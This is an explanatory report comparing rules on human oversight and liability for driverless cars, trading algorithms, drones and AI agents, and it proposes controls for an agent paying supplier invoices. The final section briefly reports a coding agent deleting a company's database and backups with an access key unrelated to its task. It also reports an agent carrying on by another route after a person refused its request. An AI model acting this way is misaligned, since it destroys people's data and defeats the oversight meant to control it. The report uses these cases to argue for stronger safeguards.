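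Under Shenzhen's regulations on intelligent connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, the owner or manager of a fully autonomous car must pay if the car is responsible for an accident while it has no driver. If a defect in the car caused the harm, the owner or manager can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller. The owner or manager is also liable for the car's traffic violations, but doesn't receive licence points. As under the German rules, the cyclist can claim from the robotaxi company without first finding out why the car failed to detect him, so the result for him is similar.

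Beijing's regulations on autonomous vehicles, in force since April 2025, are less explicit about compensation and seem to leave the order of payment largely to national law. For cars in the national pilot programme, which includes Beijing, the central government requires insurance to pay first and the company using the cars to cover the rest. That company may then recover money from whoever was responsible. The pilot rules list more potentially responsible parties than Shenzhen's do, including the developer of the driving system, the suppliers of roadside equipment and the safety officer.

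The mention of the safety officer is worrying because a company could try to make an employee who was supervising three taxis pay for the harm. China's Civil Code reduces this risk by requiring employers to pay for harm their employees cause at work. An employer can recover the money from an employee only if the employee acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

### Britain's authorised company and licensed operator

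Britain regulates companies and gives remote supervisors themselves hardly any legal role. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself only if it is authorised, and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. If nobody aboard could take over, the car also needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

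In the cyclist's case, the authorised company would have to explain why the sensors missed him, and the operator would have to explain why its employee did too. The regulator could order either of them to correct the problem, make amends or pay a penalty, without deciding whether the employee was a bad supervisor. The operator's duty also covers problems that the car fails to report, whereas the German supervisor's duties mostly don't.

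The cyclist would claim from the car's insurer. A 2018 British law requires the insurer to pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from anyone else who is liable. The car was still driving itself when it pulled out, even though a person had approved the path.

The Act does hold individuals responsible in one area, the safety information that companies give the regulator. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information, and so can the individual it has nominated to answer for that information. This covers conduct like Cruise's in California in 2023. Britain therefore makes a named person responsible for what the company tells officials, whereas Germany makes a named person responsible for what happens in the control room.

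The Act became law in May 2024, but little of this system is operating yet because most of the Act's provisions depend on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government announced that it would allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and bring in the full system in the second half of 2027. No British court or regulator has therefore had to decide how to divide responsibility for a mistaken approval between the authorised company and the operator.

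The table shows where each procedure would lead after the cyclist's crash.

| | Pays the cyclist | May have to reimburse the payer | Answers for a traffic violation | Could face a criminal charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | Manufacturer; supervisor to a limited extent | No driver to fine | Individuals only |
| California | Company, if he proves negligence or a defect | Others at fault | Manufacturer, by notice without a fine | Individuals and companies |
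| Shenzhen | Insurers, then owner or manager | Manufacturer or seller, for a defect | Owner or manager | Unsettled for remote staff |
| Britain, once in force | Insurer | Anyone else liable | Authorised company or operator, through the regulator | Individuals and companies |

### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, despite having had only limited control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the technology and the company behind it.

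Elish supports this with accidents from before self-driving cars. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. The operators and pilots made real mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid less attention to the designers who had made them likely.

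Her argument has two parts. First, a person may have too little information or time to prevent a failure. Second, a person who presses the wrong button draws attention because that makes a simpler story than a design decision made three years earlier. Better controls would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second, because a supervisor with excellent images could still take all the blame for a crash that the software half caused.

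### The Tempe prosecution

The best-known test of Elish's argument is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when an Uber test car hit her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and she looked up too late.

According to the NTSB, the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it lost track of where she was heading. Uber had also prevented the Volvo's own emergency braking from working while the test system was driving, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

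The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight. In 2019, the county prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

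Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly. She had a steering wheel, a brake and several seconds to react, and her whole job was to watch the road. A driver looking ahead could probably have braked, so her conviction was not simply a case of blaming a bystander.

The outcome still looks lopsided. Uber left one person to watch for rare events for hours, having removed the colleague and the braking system that might have made up for a lapse. The company settled with Herzberg's family and was never charged. Elish seems right about how blame was distributed, though less obviously right about control.

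German law doesn't require remote supervisors to watch the road all the time, so they can't commit Vasquez's offence of looking away. A closer comparison is the Waymo assistant in Michigan who told a car that a school bus had no active signals. If a child had been killed, a prosecutor could have pointed to a clear question, a wrong answer and the exact time, and few people would have asked why the company had let a single answer decide what the car did.

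### Whether the German supervisor is a crumple zone

The German supervisor's duties mostly begin with a signal from the car, so she is fairly well protected from liability when the car doesn't detect a problem. If the software misread a worn line and the car hit the cyclist without ever sending her a request, she would have breached none of those duties. The keeper's insurer would pay the cyclist the same compensation whether or not a person was at fault, so there is less pressure to find someone to blame.

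The supervisor is less protected once she has approved an action. After a crash, the records might prove that she clicked but not what she could have seen, so she could become a "crumple zone", taking the blame for a crash she could not have prevented. Requiring the vehicle's keeper to store what was on her screen would protect both her and the cyclist, because the images could show either that she was careless or that she had no chance to prevent the crash.

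If helpers approve the manoeuvres, it would be misleading to call the engineer named in the keeper's application responsible unless she could refuse to let a shift start with too few people. She may have had no say in how many cars the company put on the road or how many helpers it hired.

### The case for a named person

Elish's argument does not show that it would be better to hold no individual responsible. If responsibility lies only with a company, each employee can assume that somebody else has checked. A named supervisor has a reason to check carefully, and she can tell a manager who wants faster approvals that she risks losing her licence and possibly getting a criminal record. Her objections are also harder for the company to ignore, because it needs her signature.

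*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, provides some experimental support for this. Participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance checked the aid more carefully and made fewer errors by relying on it. Being accountable for other things, such as speed of response, did not have this effect. A control room that holds its staff responsible mainly for quick answers may therefore burden them with accountability without making them more careful.

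The reply to Elish works only if the named person can reduce the risk. The German supervisor can refuse a manoeuvre and deactivate a car, which gives her real power over a single journey. But a manager above her makes the decisions that matter across a fleet, by setting the number of cars and choosing what appears on the screen. If lawmakers want someone to be personally responsible for those decisions, the law should name that manager as well, much as British law does for safety information.

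The consequences should also depend on what the supervisor did. Prosecuting someone who approves a path while watching television makes sense, because the threat of a charge may deter others from similar distractions. It makes little sense to prosecute a supervisor who overlooks a small cyclist in the ninth hour of a shift, because she couldn't choose to notice him. The threat of prison might also lead her colleagues to hide near misses, which the company needs to know about to prevent crashes.

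## Human oversight duties for AI systems outside transport

Outside transport, the oldest detailed rules for overseeing software that acts by itself cover financial trading. EU trading firms must monitor their algorithms in real time and be able to cancel all open orders at once. Britain holds individual executives accountable for parts of a financial firm, whatever software those parts use. The US aviation regulator has proposed moving responsibility for drones that fly out of sight from a pilot to a company. The EU AI Act will require trained overseers for AI in hiring, lending, policing and other sensitive areas, but not before December 2027. This requirement will exclude many software agents. Singapore has written voluntary guidance specifically for AI agents.

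### What developers must build into a high-risk system

Suppose a supermarket chain in Lyon buys an AI system that reads job applications, rejects the weakest and invites the other applicants to interviews. The AI Act classifies systems for selecting job applicants as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, here the supermarket chain.

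Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the supermarket to take, or do both. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the recruiter who oversees the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
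- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which is known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The duty on automation bias is an unusual design requirement because an interface cannot make a tired person sceptical. A provider could still help, for instance by showing the recruiter the application before the system's assessment of it.

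If the system only makes recommendations, the recruiter can easily reverse its output or stop it. If it sends the emails itself, she can't take back a rejection that an applicant has already read. If she presses the stop button when 200 of 500 applicants have their answers, the other 300 are left waiting. It is unclear whether that counts as a safe state, because Article 14 doesn't define the term.

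Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But national or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, where this requirement would be disproportionate.

### What the deployer must do

The supermarket has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Article does not require a degree, licence or examination. "Authority" is probably the most useful word in it. A junior recruiter who needs her manager's approval to override a rejection would not seem to qualify.

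The Act sets no limit on how much one person may oversee, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. If the system sorts 5,000 applications a day and one recruiter oversees it for eight hours, she has just under six seconds for each application. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 settles whether that is enough. The supermarket might argue that she only needs to check a sample, while an authority could reply that Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, and that six seconds is too little "support".

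The supermarket must also monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used correctly, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. Applicants have a right to know that a high-risk system is involved in the decision, and an employer must tell staff and their representatives before using such a system on them.

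The supermarket must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Six months is short for a hiring dispute, since an applicant may not learn for a year that the system rejected everyone with a career gap. The logs may also contain little about the recruiter, because the Act expressly requires logs to identify the people who checked the results only for remote biometric identification. Article 26 also doesn't require the supermarket to give an authority the recruiter's name, whereas the keeper of a driverless vehicle in Germany must give its technical supervisor's name.

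If the supermarket neglects these duties, it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The same ceiling applies to the provider. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower. The recruiter does not face these fines because she is an employee, not the deployer.

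### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as the supermarket's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety testing, such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the wording of either Article.

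The delay arose because standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the harmonised European standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared and the others were still in preparation, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

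A system already in use before the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. The supermarket could install its system in November 2027 and use it for years without assigning a trained overseer under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Most AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long, but a provider would have a reason to describe each update as minor.

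The amendments also softened the duty to train staff about AI, which has applied since February 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that companies used to have to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge, and now must support them in learning about AI. The duty covers all AI systems, so it may be the only staff training the Act requires of a company with an ordinary software agent.

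Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives job applicants some protection. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and in most cases where such decisions are permitted, the person can demand a human review. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. An employer may therefore still be subject to the rule if a recruiter merely approves the system's decisions without examining them. Article 22 covers only decisions about people, so it does not apply if an AI agent deletes the wrong database.

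### Whether software agents are covered

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents, though the Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary. Articles 14 and 26 apply to an agent only if it is high-risk. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

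An agent usually becomes high-risk through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. According to *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The system must also serve one of the purposes specified for its area, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The list includes an agent that rejects job applicants but not one that books their train tickets. It normally doesn't include an agent that pays a company's invoices or rewrites its software either, even if a mistake could bankrupt the company.

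Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its purpose and very little on its autonomy. A simple program that ranks applicants for a human to review can be high-risk, even though a highly autonomous agent in the accounts department is not. Article 14 requires oversight only for high-risk systems, and how much it requires depends partly on their autonomy.

It is less clear which rules apply to agents sold for any kind of office work. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements show the agent choosing job candidates. According to Arthur Cox, putting a human in the process would not remove the high-risk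 label under the draft, and a company that divides a task among several linked agents would have to treat them as one system.

If the provider excludes hiring and the supermarket uses the agent for hiring anyway, the supermarket becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to meet Article 14 for software that another company designed. The 2026 amendments normally require the original provider to give the new one documentation and technical access, but not if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The supermarket would then have to obtain what it needs by contract or choose another product. This is a sensible incentive not to misuse a general agent, although a small employer may not realise that it has become a provider.

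Enforcement can also be split between EU and national authorities. When the same company develops both the model and the agent, the EU's AI Office generally supervises it as the provider, with exceptions for fields such as critical infrastructure. National authorities still supervise the employer that uses the agent. If such an agent's stop button failed, the AI Office would generally examine the button, and a national authority would check whether the employer had trained anyone to use it.

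### Trading algorithms in the EU

The AI Act doesn't list banks' trading algorithms as a high-risk use, but the EU had regulated their oversight years before it wrote the Act. When a financial firm uses a system that is high-risk, such as credit scoring, it meets the deployer's general duty to monitor by complying with the financial sector's own governance rules.

MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has set out the duties of firms that trade this way, whether they use simple programs or AI.

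A person designated by a firm's senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm, and each substantial change to an existing one, before the firm uses it. During trading hours, the trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach the people doing the monitoring. Under the German rules for driverless cars, by contrast, the supervisor mostly waits for a signal from the car. Trading oversight doesn't depend on the algorithm detecting its own errors, because a separate system compares its orders with what they should be.

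The staff need technical knowledge of the algorithms, the trading strategies, the testing and the law. The firm decides which skills they must have, and trains them when they start and regularly afterwards. Risk and compliance staff must also have the authority to challenge the traders. This authority matters because the person who wants to switch something off is often less senior than the person making money from it.

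The best-known requirement is the kill functionality, which must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it is connected to. Compliance staff must have access to it or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. The kill functionality cannot undo completed trades, so the regulation also requires limits that apply before an order leaves the firm, including caps on its price and size. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee switches it on again.

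#### Knight Capital and Citigroup

The case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows why the automatic limits are necessary. On 1 August 2012, a technician's mistake left old code running on one of its eight servers. In about 45 minutes, the firm made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. It averaged roughly 1,500 trades and $170,000 in losses a second. At that rate, the firm would have made about 7,400 trades before a supervisor received even a perfect alert five seconds in.

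Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff could intervene but did not know which intervention would stop the trades. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the losses worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, found that Knight had no adequate procedures for such an incident.

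A similar weakness appeared at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, when rules like the EU's had been in force for four years. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to an algorithm that began selling it in portions. The trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion had been sold. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and he could dismiss it without scrolling down. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, citing slow monitoring and the lack of a hard limit.

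Citigroup's trader had the competence and power that the rules require, and he eventually used that power, but his approval failed as a check. A person faced with 711 warnings will probably read none of them, so a rule that requires human confirmation also needs to limit how many confirmations a person must give.

#### Numbers, records and penalties

EU law sets no maximum number of algorithms per trader. Firms must test each year whether their computer systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, but there is no comparable test of whether a trader could handle twice as many alerts. A surge of this kind overwhelmed Waymo's assistants during the San Francisco power cut.

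Algorithmic trading rules require better records than most of the driverless rules do. A firm must be able to trace every order to a particular algorithm and to the trader, desk or client responsible for it. High-frequency traders have to keep time-stamped records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years.

For breaches, national law must allow maximum fines of at least €5 million for individuals as well as firms, or 10% of a firm's annual turnover. Authorities can also withdraw a firm's licence or bar its managers. Penalties usually fall on the firm, since most of these duties are addressed to it.

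### Britain's senior managers

Britain kept the substance of the EU's trading rules when it left the EU, and combined them with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which holds individuals responsible. Under the regime, a firm must certify every year that the people who approve or monitor its trading algorithms are fit for the job. A regulator must individually approve the senior managers above them before they take up their posts. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of statute so that regulators could write lighter ones.

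Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to show which executive was responsible for a bank's failures. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. In banks and the largest other firms, a senior manager must be responsible for every business area and management function, and a map shows how these responsibilities fit together. At least on paper, a senior manager is therefore responsible for any AI system a bank introduces.

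Before approving a senior manager, the regulator considers her honesty, competence and financial soundness. She does not have to know how to program. Her position in the firm gives her the power to delay a launch, hire more staff or withdraw a system. She may delegate the work, but must choose a suitable person and supervise them. The regime does not limit how many systems she may be responsible for, and a chief operating officer could answer for several hundred.

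If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can fine her an unlimited amount or ban her from the industry. It must prove that she failed to take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the plan in 2016 before it took effect. Under a separate criminal offence, a senior manager whose reckless decision makes a bank fail can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

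The case of Carlos Abarca comes closest to supervising a technical system. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined him £81,620 because he had relied too readily on assurances from the company running the platform and had not made sure it was ready. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

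Abarca did not write or operate the software. It was his job to decide whether there was enough evidence to go ahead, and the regulator penalised him for how he did it. He had real control over the outcome, so the penalty avoids the main injustice of the moral crumple zone. But the fine came five years after the failure, and regulators have seldom penalised senior managers, so it is hard to know how much the threat of a penalty changes behaviour. The threat may also lead managers to concentrate on documenting reasonable steps rather than taking them.

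Britain's financial regulation has no separate senior manager role for AI. Most respondents to a consultation by the regulators thought the existing structure was sufficient, according to a summary published in October 2023. But a manager cannot easily tell what counts as a reasonable step when an AI agent behaves differently from one day to the next. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct, for guidance on how much assurance it expects managers to have.

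### Drones beyond the operator's sight

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, in force since August 2016, requires every small commercial drone to have a remote pilot who is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. The pilot must be at least 16, pass a knowledge test and take refresher training every two years. The pilot must also be able to see the drone and may fly only one at a time.

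The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive these limits. It does so for light shows, in which one pilot may run several hundred drones over an area closed to the public. It has also given individual delivery companies permission to fly drones out of the pilot's sight. But case-by-case exceptions work badly for a routine service, and a rule that puts a pilot legally in charge of one aircraft makes little sense when software flies fifty.

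In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would make the company, rather than an individual pilot, responsible for safe operation. The company would appoint an operations supervisor, who answers for the safety and security of the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones in the air and intervene when necessary. The drones would largely fly themselves, so a coordinator would tell one to return or land rather than steer it with a joystick.

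Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. The company would train its people for its own aircraft and procedures, and the government would check whether they pose a security threat. The FAA's reasoning is similar to California's reasoning for dropping the permit for remote assistants.

The proposal limits fleet size but sets no fixed ratio of drones to coordinators, leaving that number largely to what the manufacturer has shown to be safe. A delivery company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could operate up to 100 active drones of no more than 55 pounds each. To exceed these limits, it would need a certificate, for which the FAA would examine the company more closely. A fleet cap is easy to inspect and limits the damage from a fault the drones share, but a company with 100 drones and one coordinator on duty could still comply.

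Unsafe drone flights can bring civil penalties of up to $75,000 per violation, and the FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate. Under the proposal, the FAA could act against the company's permit, but a flight coordinator would have no certificate to lose. This protects the coordinator from being blamed for a software fault. But unlike a pilot, the coordinator couldn't cite the risk to a personal certificate when refusing to fly in high winds. An operations supervisor with a clear right to stop flights could make up for this. Without that right, the supervisor would be little more than a contact for the FAA.

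### Guidance written for AI agents

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by its digital ministry, MDDI, describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. It is addressed to organisations that use agents, whether they built or bought them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework, issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

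Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: limiting risks in advance, making humans "meaningfully accountable", technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Limiting risks means choosing suitable tasks and restricting which tools and data an agent can access. An agent that may read the supermarket's accounts but not make payments needs much less supervision than one that may do both.

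For accountability, the framework recommends that organisations allocate responsibilities and define checkpoints at which an agent must wait for a person's approval. Suitable checkpoints include hard-to-reverse actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data, and behaviour unusual for the agent. The payment checkpoint covers the invoice-paying agent that the EU's list of sensitive uses leaves out. The framework also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check whether their human oversight works. It does not set a qualification for the people who approve actions or a maximum number of agents per person.

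The framework is not legally binding by itself, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If an agent pays a fraudster with a client's money, the client can sue under ordinary law, and if the company ignored the framework, a court might well ask why. This gives companies a reason to follow the framework, though a much weaker one if they expect nobody to trace the harm.

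The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out responsibilities for developers of the most capable models, which many agents use. Developers can choose to sign it to show how they meet the AI Act's binding duties on models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for serious risks. Signatories must assign four tasks: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving independent assurance that this management works. They must also give the people assigned these tasks enough staff, money, information and computing power.

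This is similar to the British map of responsibilities, and the requirement to provide resources is more explicit than anything in the rules for driverless cars. But under the code, no regulator approves the individuals or can fine them personally. The tasks also concern the model as a whole, so a developer's head of risk can answer for how the company tested a model but will know nothing about the agent that a supermarket has connected to its payroll.

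The table compares the people responsible under each set of rules. The AI Act's row describes duties that do not yet apply, and the last drone row describes the 2025 proposal.

| Rules | Who is responsible | Competence | Powers | How many systems | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Overseers chosen by the deployer; no name sent to an authority | "Necessary" competence and training | Override, reverse, stop | No limit | Company: €15 million or 3% of turnover |
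| EU algorithmic trading | Person who authorises the algorithm; trader in charge; independent risk control | Technical and legal knowledge, defined by the firm | Cancel all unexecuted orders | No limit | Firms and individuals: fines; loss of licence or a ban |
| British senior managers | Executive approved by a regulator | Fit and proper for the post | Those of her position in the firm | Everything in her area | Unlimited fine; ban; prison for recklessly causing a bank to fail |
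| US drones, Part 107 | Remote pilot | Knowledge test and certificate | Final say over the flight | One, unless waived | Fine; loss of certificate |
| US drones, proposed Part 108 | Company, operations supervisor and flight coordinators | Company training and security check | Intervene in a flight | No fixed ratio; 100 active drones under a delivery permit | Mainly against the company |
| Singapore's framework for agents | People chosen by the organisation | Training recommended | Approve actions at checkpoints | No limit | None under the framework |

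## Applying the vehicle rules to AI agents

Most of the German procedure for driverless cars would suit an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers. The company can list the suppliers, cap the amounts and hold a doubtful payment until a trained person releases it. The procedure is much less suitable for agents with open-ended tasks. In either case, it depends on a person checking properly before approving, and people often don't. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 reviewers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw.

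No country with these vehicle rules seems to have extended them to AI agents. Scholars and policy bodies have proposed several parts of such an extension separately. The complete version for supplier payments is an inference from the vehicle rules, and a table shows which parts have a published counterpart.

### A changed bank account

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human approval of each step. Suppose a furniture maker uses one to pay its 400 suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery note, and instructs the bank to pay. An invoice for €48,000 arrives from a timber merchant the company has used for six years. It matches the order and the delivery note, but gives a new bank account. The merchant may have changed banks, or a criminal may have broken into its email and sent the invoice, which is a common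 fraud.

If the company followed the German procedure, this would happen:

1. The agent pays routine invoices by itself, and nobody has to watch.
2. The new account number triggers a stop. The agent holds this payment and continues with the others.
3. The agent proposes paying the new account and sends the supervisor its evidence: the invoice, both account numbers, the email announcing the change and the record of earlier payments.
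4. The supervisor telephones the merchant, using the number in the company's own files. She then approves the payment, refuses it or specifies something else, such as paying the old account.
5. The payment software checks her instruction. It refuses to pay if the account is in somebody else's name, the amount is over the limit or the company has already paid the invoice.
6. The bank transfers the money.

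The held payment is equivalent to a minimal-risk condition. It is safer than a car stopped in a traffic lane, because the merchant can usually wait a day. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly recommends confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. It also proposes that software trace which planned actions depend on the held one and continue with the rest, so that companies aren't tempted to remove the prompts to save time.

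The telephone call lets the supervisor check the agent's proposal for herself, whereas a robotaxi's assistant usually sees only what the car sends. This check matters because everything in the proposal may come from the criminal's email. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists "an independent basis for judgment" among the requirements for runtime oversight, along with a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint suited to the risk and the power to stop the action.

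The check on the supervisor's instruction can also be more independent for an AI agent than for a car, whose check relies on the same sensors and software that proposed the path. The furniture maker can use an ordinary program with fixed rules that a convincing email would not change. Its bank also has to compare the payee's name with the account number, as euro area banks have been required to do since October 2025. These checks will sometimes refuse a genuine payment, for instance when the merchant trades under a different name. A colleague could then release the payment by a slower route, which is easier than sending someone to fetch a car.

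The supervisor's refusal must also bind the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines how software practitioners decide on agents' requests for permission. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach. If the supervisor refuses the new account, the payment software should block that account for this invoice and every later one until she lifts the block.

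### The agent's operating area

The list of approved suppliers and a spending cap, say €50,000 per payment, would form the agent's operating area. Its operational design domain would be the kinds of invoice the developer designed and tested it for. A handwritten invoice in Hungarian from an approved supplier might be inside the operating area but outside the design domain, just as fog can put a robotaxi outside its design domain on an approved street.

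Researchers have proposed applying the design domain outside transport. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) would describe any AI system's domain by its application and users, among other things, so that a company that only bought the system can still assess the risks. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further and would make the domain a certified condition for any action. Its example is a robot that could easily cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours. Similarly, the robotaxi behind the lorry could drive round it but lacks the authority.

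A German authority approves the streets where driverless vehicles may operate, but no authority could sensibly approve every company's list of suppliers. A company's finance director could approve its list instead, and its auditor or insurer could check how often the list changes and who changes it.

Writing these limits into the agent's instructions would not be enough. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was working in a separate test environment when a login problem stopped it. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it found in a file unrelated to the task. The founder was still restoring service thirty hours later.

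The furniture maker should therefore give the agent a bank login that can pay only listed accounts, and only up to the cap. Adding an account to the list should require a separate login that the agent cannot access. MDDI's announcement of Singapore's framework for agents includes a similar control, which restricts agents to whitelisted services.

### Who supervises, and how quickly

The company would name a supervisor and train her. She would need to know how invoices work, how fraudsters operate and when a supplier's explanation sounds wrong, so an engineering degree would be of little use.

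One experiment suggests that a supervisor's knowledge of the work matters more than experience with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the defects, and advanced programmers resolved 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that an experienced bookkeeper would supervise a bookkeeping agent better than an AI specialist would.

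The supervisor also needs the power to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for describing overseers' competence, authority and responsibility, and applies it to air traffic control. Controllers handle individual aircraft, while their supervisors watch the whole shift. Between them they can override the software, disable a faulty system and redistribute work. The furniture maker's supervisor should be able to halt all the agent's payments, including when she has more requests than she can check.

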